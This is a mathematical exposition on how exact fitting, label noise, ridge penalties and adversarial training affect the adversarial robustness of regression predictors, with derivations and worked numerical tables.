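The adversarial risk is at least $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2$, so it is enough to show that the coefficient vector is long. Averaging over the label noise gives

$$\mathbb E\|\hat w\|^2\;\ge\;\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\left[(XX^\top)^{-1}\right],$$

and the trace is the sum of the reciprocals of the $n$ eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. The strong directions can make at most $k^*$ of these eigenvalues large. The other $n-k^*$ are at most a constant times $S$, by the same lemma that produced the built-in penalty. Since $k^*$ is much smaller than $n$, the trace is at least of order $n/S$, and therefore

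$$R_{\text{adv}}\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\varepsilon^2\,\frac{n\sigma^2}{S}.$$

(Hao and Zhang instead add up the contributions of the separate directions and reach the same bound.) In the example, $n\sigma^2/S$ is 100, as in the table.

In the fourth condition, $n\sigma^2/S$ is the noise variance divided by the built-in penalty. If $\sigma$ were 0.1 in the example, the variance and the penalty would be equal, the noise would contribute a squared length of 1, and the predictor would be about as robust as the true rule allows. With $\sigma=0.01$, the noise would hardly matter. Hao and Zhang also remark that without noise the interpolator is a projection of the true coefficients, so it can't be longer than they are.

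For large samples, though, the fourth condition is easy to meet. Under the second condition, $S/n$ goes to zero whenever the label depends on some fixed strong direction, so any constant amount of noise eventually exceeds it. The fourth condition can hold even if the noise shrinks as the sample grows. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the noise variance falls as $n^{-1/4}$ and $S/n$ falls as $n^{-1/2}$. When the sample grows from ten thousand examples to a hundred million, the noise variance drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and its contribution to the standard risk drops from about 0.002 to 0.000002, but its contribution to the squared length rises from about 10 to 100, ignoring constant factors.

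The conflict is between accuracy on the strong directions, which needs a small $S/n$, and a short coefficient vector, which needs a large one. Changing the variance of the million weak directions, with everything else in the example the same, gives:

| Variance of each weak direction | Built-in penalty $S/n$ | Standard risk | Attack term at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 100 |
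| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The first two rows have nearly the same standard risk, but their attack terms differ by a factor of 100. In the last row, the interpolator is nearly as robust as the true rule, whose attack term is 0.01, but it recovers only half of the real coefficient. The third row is a tolerable compromise for this budget. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, no explicit ridge penalty gives both a standard risk that falls quickly and a bounded adversarial risk.

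Despite the divergence to infinity, the attack's effect on any one data set can be small. The attack adds $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{S/n}$ to the error, so it matters when $\varepsilon$ is comparable to $\sqrt{S/n}$ or larger. In the example, this threshold is 0.1, while a typical input has length 3.3. A budget of 0.01 would add only 0.1 to the error.

### Is the minimum-norm rule to blame?

Infinitely many linear rules fit the labels exactly, but none is much safer against Euclidean attacks than the minimum-norm interpolator. The lower bound $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2$ applies to all of them, and the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest norm by definition. In the million-direction example, every linear rule that fits all thousand labels has a squared norm of at least about 100. For linear predictors, the vulnerability therefore comes from fitting the noise exactly, and using the minimum-norm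 rule limits it.

If the attack budget is measured in another norm, the least sensitive linear interpolator is the one with the smallest dual norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends benign overfitting to interpolators that minimize an $\ell_p$ norm for a fixed $p$ above 1. It also finds that for $p=1$, the norm that matters when an attacker can change every coordinate of an input a little, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian. These results concern standard risk and don't bound the sensitivity.

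A nonlinear predictor has more freedom, since it could fit each noisy label with a narrow spike and stay smooth everywhere else. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, work out how well any such rule can do. The inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with a density that is nowhere close to zero or infinity. The true function has smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), and $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. They count a rule as an interpolator if it comes within a tolerance $\kappa$ of every training label, where $\kappa=0$ means an exact fit. Then they ask how small the best interpolator can keep its adversarial risk on the least favourable true function. Up to constant factors, the answer is

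$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}+\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb E\max_{k:\,\|x_k-x\|\le\varepsilon}\left(|\xi_k|-\kappa\right)_+^2dx ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Estimators of every kind pay the first two terms, one because the true function varies within the attacker's reach and one because the sample is finite. Only interpolators pay the third.

A short proof shows that any predictor that fits noisy labels exactly must incur extra error under attack. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so that the labels are pure noise. An exact interpolator outputs $\xi_k$ at the training input $x_k$. The attacker moves the test input to whichever training input within reach has the largest noise, where the error is $|\xi_k|$. The argument doesn't depend on the predictor's values between the training inputs, so no choice of network architecture or training method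 can avoid this error. Peng and Yang also show that the bound can be attained by taking a good ordinary estimator and changing its values only at the training inputs, or in tiny neighbourhoods around them if the predictor has to be continuous.

Without an attacker, these changes cost nothing, and earlier work had already shown that interpolators can match the best possible rate of standard risk. With an attacker, the cost depends on $n\varepsilon^d$, which is roughly the number of training inputs within reach. For exact fitting with Gaussian noise:

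- If $n\varepsilon^d$ goes to zero, the extra term is of order $n\varepsilon^d$.
- If at least about one training input is within reach, the risk no longer goes to zero.
- If $n\varepsilon^d$ exceeds a constant times $\log n$, the risk grows like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, because the attacker picks the worst of more and more noisy labels. Always predicting zero is then better, since the true function is bounded.

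Fitting the labels only approximately doesn't help much unless the approximation is loose. The extra term becomes harmless when the slack $\kappa$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. But the largest of $n$ Gaussian noise terms is also of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so a rule with that much slack hardly has to fit the noise.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves the same logarithmic growth for certain interpolators that minimize a norm on functions instead of coefficients. In one case, which closely resembles the linear tail, the similarity of two inputs is a smooth function plus a very narrow spike that is almost zero unless the inputs nearly coincide. The spike adds a multiple of the identity to the matrix of similarities between training inputs, just as the tail adds $S$ to the diagonal of $XX^\top$. The resulting interpolator's standard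 risk goes to zero, but its adversarial risk diverges if the attacker can reach the spikes.

### More data can make it worse

The minimax bound implies that an interpolator can become less robust as the sample grows, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". With a fixed attack budget, more data puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach, and the fitted function needs more spikes. If about $\log n$ of the $n$ training inputs are within reach for a given $\varepsilon$, increasing the sample size to a higher power of $n$ with the same $\varepsilon$ raises the risk from order $\log\log n$ to order $\log n$.

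The linear example has a more severe version of the same problem. The squared length of its weight vector is close to $n\sigma^2/S$, which grows in proportion to $n$ while $n$ is far below a million. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack term is about 0.1 with 100 examples, 1 with 1,000 and 10 with 10,000. In ordinary least squares, by contrast, more examples average out the noise.

Peng and Yang tested six methods on simulated data with one input, uniform on $[-2,2]$, and Gaussian label noise. For the true function $x^3-x$ and 80 training examples, the median adversarial risks over 100 repetitions were:

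| Method | Fit to the labels | No attack | $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | not forced | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, adjusted at the training inputs | within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, adjusted at the training inputs | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
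| Minimum-norm two-layer network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows are the most informative. Their functions differ only at the 80 training inputs, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them, yet the closest fit has three times the adversarial risk of the original. The singular-kernel method puts infinite weight on a training input at its exact location. Its standard risk converges at the best possible rate, and it performs nearly as well as the original when there is no attack, but far worse under attack. The network's figures are very uncertain, with standard errors of 0.8 and 2.2.

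The curse of sample size also appeared for the function $x+\cos 3x$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples raised the risk of the singular-kernel method from 1.233 to 2.246, while the risk of local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

On real data, they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel consumption, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With only weight and horsepower as inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the median test error rose from 0.595 after 30 passes through the data to 0.681 after 1,000. When an attacker could change each input by 0.1, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. With all the predictors, the increase under attack was smaller. The error under attack was lowest after about 20 passes, earlier than the error without an attack.

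This agrees with the theory but is a weaker test of it than the simulation. Nobody knows the true function for the cars, and a thousand passes of training change many things besides the fit to the noise. The final figure under attack also has a large standard error of 1.2.

### Two different reasons for fragility

Peng and Yang's theorem doesn't contain Hao and Zhang's as a special case, because a linear rule can fit $n$ arbitrary labels only if there are at least $n$ input dimensions, and Peng and Yang hold the dimension fixed while $n$ grows. In their setting, the attacker moves an input onto a training input. In the million-direction example, two inputs are typically about 4.7 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't get close to a training input. The attack still succeeds because a linear rule can't limit the effect of fitting a label to a small region around the training input.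 A coefficient that corrects one training label changes the prediction for every input in proportion to that input's component along the coefficient's direction, and the worst shift combines the effects of a thousand such corrections.

A nonlinear rule could avoid this. One such rule fits the strong direction alone by least squares, then changes the prediction to the observed label only at the thousand training inputs. This rule fits the training labels exactly and has a standard risk of 0.001, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 to its error. So in high dimensions exact fitting does not by itself cause fragility, and the linearity of the original predictor is part of the explanation.

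Peng and Yang recognize that higher dimension helps interpolators by leaving more room between data points. The budget at which an attacker starts to reach training inputs is of order $n^{-1/d}$. For 1,000 examples, this is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.03 in two and 0.5 in ten. Even so, they conclude that networks which interpolate are fundamentally incapable of robustness against such attacks. The theorem does not support that conclusion for inputs such as photographs, which have thousands of pixels. If photographs filled the cube of possible pixel values as evenly as the theorem assumes, an attacker making small changes to the pixels would practically never reach a training image. Real photographs occupy a small part of that cube and may lie closer together, but then the density assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies as stated.

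## Exact fitting without label noise

Donhauser and colleagues prove that exact fitting can do harm under attack even without label noise, and that ridge regression does better. In the million-direction example, the minimum-norm interpolator was vulnerable because it turned label noise into a long coefficient vector. That can't be the cause here, because without noise the interpolator's coefficient vector is never longer than the true one. Low-variance directions can't be the cause either, because every direction in the paper's setting has the same variance.

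### The interpolator as a projection

With no noise, the labels are $y=Xw$. Substituting this into the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator gives

$$\hat w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Xw=\Pi w,$$

where $\Pi$ projects a vector onto the span of the training inputs. The projection can't lengthen $w$, but it can turn it, and then the fitted rule responds to shifts that the true rule ignores.

Suppose the label equals the first of two inputs, and the only training example is $(1,1)$ with label 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit this example exactly. The minimum-norm fit uses 0.5 and 0.5, which have length 0.71, while the true coefficients, 1 and 0, have length 1. Raising the second input by 0.1 leaves the true value unchanged but moves the minimum-norm prediction by 0.05. This error comes from choosing the shortest exact fit when the data can't determine the right one. Exact fitting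 alone doesn't cause it, because the true rule also fits the label exactly.

### The setting and the formula

Donhauser and colleagues assume independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and a true coefficient vector $w$ of length 1. The attacker may add any consistent perturbation (a shift at right angles to $w$) of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$, so the true rule has zero adversarial risk. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $\rho=d/n$ fixed.

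Split the coefficient error into a part of length $E_\parallel$ along $w$ and a part of length $E_\perp$ at right angles to it. Since all variances are 1, the standard risk is $R=E_\parallel^2+E_\perp^2$. Only the perpendicular part helps the attacker, and the full adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=E_\parallel^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)E_\perp^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;E_\perp\sqrt{E_\parallel^2+E_\perp^2}.$$

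For ridge regression, both errors converge to fixed values. Let $q(\lambda)$ be the limit of $E_\parallel$, the part of the true coefficient that the fit misses:

$$q(\lambda)=\frac{\rho-1-\lambda+\sqrt{(\rho-1-\lambda)^2+4\rho\lambda}}{2\rho}.$$

Without noise, the theorem is then equivalent to

$$R\to q-\lambda q',\qquad E_\perp^2\to R-q^2,$$

where $q'$ is the derivative of $q$ with respect to $\lambda$. Donhauser and colleagues write $q$ as $\lambda m(-\lambda)$, where $m$ is the Stieltjes transform, a standard function in random matrix theory that encodes the distribution of the sample eigenvalues. (Their appendix gives $m$ itself a finite limit as $\lambda\to0$ when $d>n$. In fact it grows like $(1-n/d)/\lambda$, because $d-n$ of the sample eigenvalues are zero, but the product has a finite limit and the theorem stands.) Their simulations with 1,000 examples closely match the limiting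 values.

For the interpolator, the projection gives the same answer with less algebra. The training inputs span a random $n$-dimensional subspace of the $d$ dimensions, so the projection keeps on average a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The fitted coefficient along $w$ is also $n/d$, because $w\cdot\Pi w=\|\Pi w\|^2$. Therefore

$$E_\parallel=1-\frac nd,\qquad E_\perp^2=\frac nd\left(1-\frac nd\right),\qquad R=1-\frac nd .$$

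### Eight inputs for every example

Take $d/n=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$. The interpolator has length 0.354, about a third of the true length, but seven-eighths of its squared length is perpendicular to $w$. Its error is 0.875 along $w$ and 0.331 perpendicular to it, and its standard risk is 0.875. The formula gives

$$R_{\text{adv}}=0.766+1.16\times0.109+0.197=1.09 .$$

The general formula gives the same result, since $q(0)=14/16=0.875$ and $0.875-0.875^2=0.109$. A predictor that always outputs zero uses no data, yet its risk of 1.0 is lower than the interpolator's risk under attack.

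Most of the increase in risk comes from the last term, 0.197, which is large because the interpolator's ordinary errors are large and the attacker knows their signs. The attack term $\varepsilon^2E_\perp^2$ is only 0.0175. If the attacker had to add the same shift to every input, the risk would rise only to 0.89. In the million-direction example, by contrast, the attack term was 1 and the standard risk was 0.002.

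None of this comes from low-variance directions. The population variances are all 1, and the non-zero sample eigenvalues lie between about 3.3 and 14.7, so fitting never involves dividing by a small number. The standard risk is so high because the training data have no variance along the other $d-n$ directions, while new inputs vary there as much as in any other direction.

The loss is also bounded, whereas fitting noisy labels can make the adversarial risk diverge. For the interpolator, the formula reduces to

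$$R_{\text{adv}}=\left(1-\frac nd\right)\left(1+\varepsilon^2\frac nd+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi d}}\right).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.4$, this is at most about 1.10 for any ratio of inputs to examples. The second bracket, the ratio of adversarial to standard risk, stays below 1.80. So at this budget, an interpolator that is accurate on ordinary inputs remains fairly accurate under attack. The result concerns predictors that were already inaccurate without an attack.

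At $d/n=8$, adding label noise with a variance of 0.2 would raise the interpolator's adversarial risk from 1.09 to 1.15. Most of the gap between its risk and the true rule's is therefore present even without label noise.

### Why ridge regression does better

Without noise, ridge regression can't improve the standard risk here. The part of the true rule that the interpolator misses, $w-\Pi w$, is perpendicular to the interpolator, so multiplying the interpolator by a factor $c$ gives a standard risk of $1-(2c-c^2)\,n/d$, which is smallest at $c=1$. The slope is zero there, so a little shrinkage raises the squared error along $w$ by almost exactly as much as it lowers the squared perpendicular error. Perpendicular error has more weight under attack, so a little shrinkage lowers the adversarial risk.

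The difference is easier to see in lengths than in squares. The interpolator's coefficient along $w$ is only 0.125, while its perpendicular part is 0.331. Shrinking both by 10 per cent adds 0.0125 to the error along $w$ and removes 0.033 from the perpendicular error. Ridge regression has nearly this effect, as the limiting values for $d/n=8$ show:

| $\lambda$ | Error along $w$ | Perpendicular error | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, $\varepsilon=0.4$ |
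|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolator) | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.875 | 1.090 |
| 3 | 0.911 | 0.236 | 0.886 | 1.037 |
| 20 | 0.965 | 0.096 | 0.941 | 1.001 |
| 60 | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Infinite (always zero) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Donhauser and colleagues find that the best $\lambda$ rises with $d/n$. Solving their formula numerically at $\varepsilon=0.4$ gives:

| $d/n$ | Interpolator's adversarial risk | Best $\lambda$ | Adversarial risk at the best $\lambda$ |
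|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.2 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 1.019 | 3.6 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 1.090 | about 60 | 0.999 |

The best $\lambda$ rises with $d/n$ partly because the non-zero sample eigenvalues average $d/n$, so the same shrinkage needs a larger $\lambda$. But the best $\lambda$ rises much faster than this average, from a tenth of it at $d/n=2$ to more than seven times it at $d/n=8$. The main reason is that the perpendicular part of the interpolator is $\sqrt{d/n-1}$ times as long as the part along $w$. With more inputs per example, each unit of true coefficient comes with more perpendicular coefficient, which makes it less worth keeping.

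At $d/n=8$, ridge regression lowers the risk from 1.09 to 0.999 only by shrinking the predictor almost to zero, and the result barely beats a constant zero predictor. The direction gets slightly worse, with the angle between the fitted and true vectors growing from 69 degrees at $\lambda=0$ towards 71 degrees as $\lambda$ increases. Once $d/n$ exceeds $\pi/(2\varepsilon^2)$, about 9.8 at this budget, no finite $\lambda$ beats the constant zero predictor. At $d/n=2$ the best ridge predictor is useful, but it reduces the risk by less than 3 per cent.

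### Classifiers, where length doesn't matter

Rescaling a classifier's coefficients doesn't change its decisions, so pure shrinkage should not help. Donhauser and colleagues found roughly this when they simulated logistic regression with Euclidean attacks and trained on perturbed inputs. Even the best ridge penalty hardly reduced either risk.

Ridge did help in the classification setting described earlier, where the label depends on one input and the attacker may change every input by 0.1. With 1,000 examples and 8,000 inputs, both risks on new data rose substantially when the ridge penalty was reduced further after the classifier resisted every attack on the training data. This happened even when the training attacks were consistent.

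They conjecture that a weak penalty gives more weight to the examples closest to the decision boundary. To move all of these away from the boundary, the classifier has to spread its coefficients over many irrelevant inputs. An attacker who can change every input can then shift the output in proportion to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With a stronger penalty, the average example matters more, and the coefficients concentrate on fewer inputs. The simulations support this explanation but don't prove it.

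An experiment by Donhauser and colleagues separates the effect of exact fitting from that of label noise. When they flipped a moderate share of the training labels, the unpenalized classifier became more robust because it could no longer fit all the training data. They don't recommend this as a defence, and a well-chosen ridge penalty still gave a lower risk at every noise level they tried.

### Training against an attacker

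Adversarial training chooses the coefficients that minimize the average squared error when an attacker perturbs each training input. For a linear predictor and a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, it minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\left(|y_k-\hat w\cdot x_k|+\varepsilon\|\hat w\|\right)^2 .$$

Adversarial training often fits the training data exactly, even though its penalty on $\|\hat w\|$ resembles the ridge penalty. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove that if $d>n$ and $X$ has rank $n$, there is a threshold $\bar\varepsilon>0$ such that the minimum-norm interpolator minimizes the adversarial training objective if and only if $0<\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon$. The theorem holds with or without label noise, and also for budgets in other norms if the interpolator minimizes the dual norm.

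To find the threshold, solve the problem

$$\max_\alpha\ \alpha\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1,$$

where $\alpha$ has one entry per training example and the norm is the one that limits the attacker. If $\hat\alpha$ is the solution, then

$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\max_k|\hat\alpha_k|}.$$

For Euclidean attacks there is a direct formula, $\hat\alpha=(XX^\top)^{-1}y/\|\hat w\|$, with $\hat w$ the interpolator.

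The entry $\hat\alpha_k$ measures how costly label $k$ is to fit. If the fit may miss that label by a small amount $t$, the coefficient vector can become shorter by $|\hat\alpha_k|t$. This has two effects on the objective:

- The error on example $k$ raises it by $2\varepsilon\|\hat w\|t/n$.
- The shorter coefficient vector lowers it by $2\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\||\hat\alpha_k|t$, because the attack is weaker on all $n$ examples.

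Fitting label $k$ inexactly can lower the objective only if $\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_k|>1/n$. Below the threshold, no label satisfies this condition, so no small departure from the interpolator improves the objective. Because the objective is convex, no large departure improves it either.

Ridge regression behaves differently because its objective contains the plain squared error. Missing a label by a small $t$ adds only $t^2/n$ to the objective, while the shorter coefficients this allows reduce the penalty in proportion to $t$. For any $\lambda > 0$, ridge regression therefore doesn't fit the labels exactly, with or without noise, unless they are all zero. Under adversarial training, the attacker already pushes every prediction away from its label, so missing a label by a small $t$ adds to an existing error and increases the loss in proportion to $t$.

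*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), an earlier version of this work, shows that with a single training example, the threshold equals the length of the input. As the budget passes this threshold, adversarial training switches from fitting the label exactly to setting every coefficient to zero.

### How the threshold grows

In simulations with 60 examples and independent Gaussian inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold rises with $d/n$. The 2022 paper shows the same effect with 100 examples and a fixed training budget, where adding inputs eventually makes the training error drop abruptly to zero.

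In the noise-free setting with equal variances, the growth has a simple approximate form. The entries of $\hat\alpha$ behave like independent Gaussian variables with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n(d-n)}$, which gives

$$\bar\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt{d/n-1}}{M},$$

where $M$ is the largest magnitude among $n$ standard Gaussian variables, about 3.4 for 1,000 examples. The threshold is then about 0.29 at $d/n=2$, 0.50 at $d/n=4$ and 0.77 at $d/n=8$. For a fixed ratio it falls as $n$ grows, but so slowly that bringing it down from 0.77 to 0.4 would take more than ten billion examples.

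Ribeiro and colleagues also bound the threshold using only the singular values of $X$. For 1,000 examples and 8,000 inputs, the bounds are roughly 0.06 and 11, a range wide enough to make the exact calculation worthwhile.

The size of the inputs matters when comparing thresholds. Ribeiro and colleagues tested five kinds of data, including wheat genomes, and in all five the threshold grew relative to the average size of an input. In one, made by passing medical measurements through random cosine functions, the threshold itself appeared to shrink, but the inputs shrank faster.

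### The same fit, optimal in training and poor on new inputs

At $d/n=8$ with 1,000 examples, the budget of 0.4 is well below the threshold of 0.77, so an analyst who trains against attacks of the size expected at test time will get the minimum-norm interpolator. Under consistent attacks on new inputs, this interpolator does worse than always predicting zero.

The two results don't conflict, because they evaluate the predictor on different inputs. On the training examples the interpolator has no ordinary error, so the attacker can add only $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|$. New inputs have large components outside the span of the training data, and there the interpolator is wrong before the attack begins. With $\varepsilon=0.4$ throughout:

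| Predictor | Training inputs, any shift | New inputs, no attack | New inputs, consistent shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.02 | 0.875 | 1.09 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda=60$ | 0.78 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| True rule | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The interpolator is eight times better than the true rule by the training criterion, because both fit the labels exactly and the interpolator has a smaller norm. Although the interpolator is the least sensitive exact linear fit, the true rule is also an exact fit and predicts better under attack. The interpolator would do poorly even without the difference between training and test shifts. If the attacker could also use unrestricted shifts on new inputs, with the right answer fixed, the interpolator's adversarial risk would be 1.11, compared with 1 for the zero predictor and 0.16 for the true rule.

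Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a larger threshold should make the interpolator more robust on new inputs, and support this with the bound

$$\sqrt{R_{\text{adv}}}-\sqrt R\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\bar\varepsilon}\sqrt{\text{adversarial training error at budget }\bar\varepsilon}.$$

The bound is correct, but the threshold cancels out of it. An interpolator's adversarial training error at budget $\bar\varepsilon$ is $\bar\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2$, so the right-hand side simplifies to $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|$. A high threshold therefore adds no protection beyond that of a short coefficient vector. The bound also limits only the increase caused by the attack, not the standard risk, which is the interpolator's main weakness here.

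The theorem also corrects a remark by Donhauser and colleagues, who say that adversarial training with unrestricted Euclidean shifts prevents interpolation and so acts much like ridge regression. Below the threshold, the error on the unperturbed labels does reach zero, although the training error under attack can't, as they say. The comparison with ridge regression applies only to larger budgets. Training only against consistent shifts would recover the true rule in this noise-free setting, but Donhauser and colleagues point out that this amounts to knowing the direction of $w$ in advance.

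An analyst could still get a shorter coefficient vector from adversarial training by using a larger budget than the attacker's. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that all coefficients become zero once the budget reaches $\|X^\top y\|/\sum_k|y_k|$. At $d/n=8$ this threshold is about 3.8, more than nine times the attacker's budget of 0.4, and budgets between 0.77 and 3.8 shrink the coefficients partially. In their experiments too, the training budget that gave the lowest error under attack did not always match the test budget.

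## How much regularization lowers worst-case risk, and what it costs

With equal input variances and no label noise, even the best ridge penalty lowered worst-case risk only a little. Ridge regression helps far more when label noise has produced large coefficients along weak directions, because a single penalty can shrink those coefficients almost to zero while leaving those along strong directions nearly intact. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how much of the true rule lies along the directions that the penalty suppresses.

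### Ridge regression as a filter

Ridge regression works as a filter: it multiplies the true coefficient $w_i$ and the least-squares noise, which has variance $\sigma^2/(n\mu_i)$, by the same factor $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$. Averaged over training sets, direction $i$ adds to the standard risk

$$\mu_i\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu_i+\lambda}\right)^2w_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}\right)^2$$

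and to the attack term

$$\varepsilon^2\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}\right)^2\left(w_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\mu_i}\right).$$

In ridge regression, the only part of the standard risk (the risk on ordinary inputs) that grows with $\lambda$ is the part that contains $w_i^2$. This part is the error from the filter removing some of the real effect.

For the two sensors, with $n=100$, $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and true coefficients of 1 and 0, the averages are:

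| $\lambda$ | Typical coefficient on the difference | Standard risk | Attack term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.020 | 1.01 |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.013 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

At $\lambda=0.01$, shrinking the true coefficient on the sum adds only 0.0001 to the standard risk, while suppressing the noise on the difference lowers it by 0.01. Both risks therefore fall as $\lambda$ increases to 0.01. The adversarial risk drops from about 1.25 to about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the true rule. Beyond $\lambda=0.01$, the standard risk rises quickly and the attack term can fall only slightly further.

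Unlike least squares, the filter also limits the standard deviation of each noise coefficient. The limit is $\sigma/(2\sqrt{n\lambda})$, reached where $\mu_i=\lambda$. With these numbers it is 0.5, however weak the direction.

Regularization can also remove a real effect. For the thermometers on either side of a panel, the true coefficient on the difference between the readings is 10, and ridge regression with $\lambda=0.01$ shrinks it to 0.1, along with the noise in its estimate. The standard risk hardly changes, because losing the effect adds 0.0098, about the same as the 0.01 that noise adds in least squares. If someone falsifies the readings, ridge regression lowers the attack term from about 2 to 0.01. If the temperatures really change, it doesn't help, because it replaces a random coefficient error of about 10 with a systematic error of 9.9, and the attack term stays close to 1.

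### Adding a penalty to a million weak directions

In the million-direction example, the weak directions already act like a penalty of 0.01 on the strong coefficient. Adding an explicit penalty of $\lambda=0.09$ raises the total to 0.1. The weak directions then remove only a tenth of the error that the strong coefficient leaves on each training label, instead of all of it. Each weak coefficient is therefore a tenth as large, and the sum of their squares falls from 100 to 1.

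| $\lambda$ | Squared length along the weak directions | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolator) | 100 | 0.002 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.072 |
| 0.09 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.041 | 0.077 |

An explicit penalty of 0.09 is close to the best for this attack. It multiplies the standard risk by more than four and divides the adversarial risk by more than twenty. Raising the variance of the weak directions until the built-in penalty reached 0.1 gave a similar standard risk but left an attack term of 0.11, compared with 0.018 under the explicit penalty. That change still forced the predictor to fit every label, which the explicit penalty does not do.

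### The best linear predictor under attack

Suppose the analyst knew the true coefficients and the covariance exactly. Ridge shrinkage could still be worthwhile, because a true rule with large coefficients on weak directions is itself sensitive. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove that for Gaussian inputs, Euclidean attacks and a fixed right answer, the linear predictor with the lowest adversarial risk always has coefficients

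$$\hat w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}\,w_i$$

for some $\lambda$ between zero and infinity. Setting the derivative of the adversarial risk to zero gives this form, and also gives the penalty:

$$\lambda=\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt R}{\|\hat w\|}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\|\hat w\|+c\sqrt R}{\sqrt R+c\,\varepsilon\|\hat w\|},\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80 .$$

Both $R$ and $\hat w$ depend on $\lambda$, so the equation usually needs a numerical solution. When the ordinary error $\sqrt R$ equals the attack's effect $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|$, the equation reduces to $\lambda=\varepsilon^2$.

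For small budgets the best penalty is exactly zero. The true rule has no ordinary error, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the error's sign. Moving the coefficients from $w$ to $w-\Delta$ shortens them, which lowers the attack term by about $2\varepsilon^2\,w\cdot\Delta$. But it also creates an ordinary error of typical size $\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i\Delta_i^2}$, and the attacker can now exploit its sign, which adds $2c\,\varepsilon\|w\|$ times that size. Some choice of $\Delta$ gives a net gain only if

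$$\varepsilon>\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|w\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}},\qquad \|w\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2=\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{\mu_i}.$$

Even a modest true coefficient on a weak direction makes $\|w\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ large and brings this threshold down. With the variances of the two sensors and $\varepsilon=0.1$:

| True coefficients | Threshold budget | Best $\lambda$ | Best coefficients | Its standard risk | Its adversarial risk | True rule's adversarial risk |
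|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.999 and 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.036 | 1.01 |

There is also a budget above which the best predictor is always zero. In all three rows it is about 1.25.

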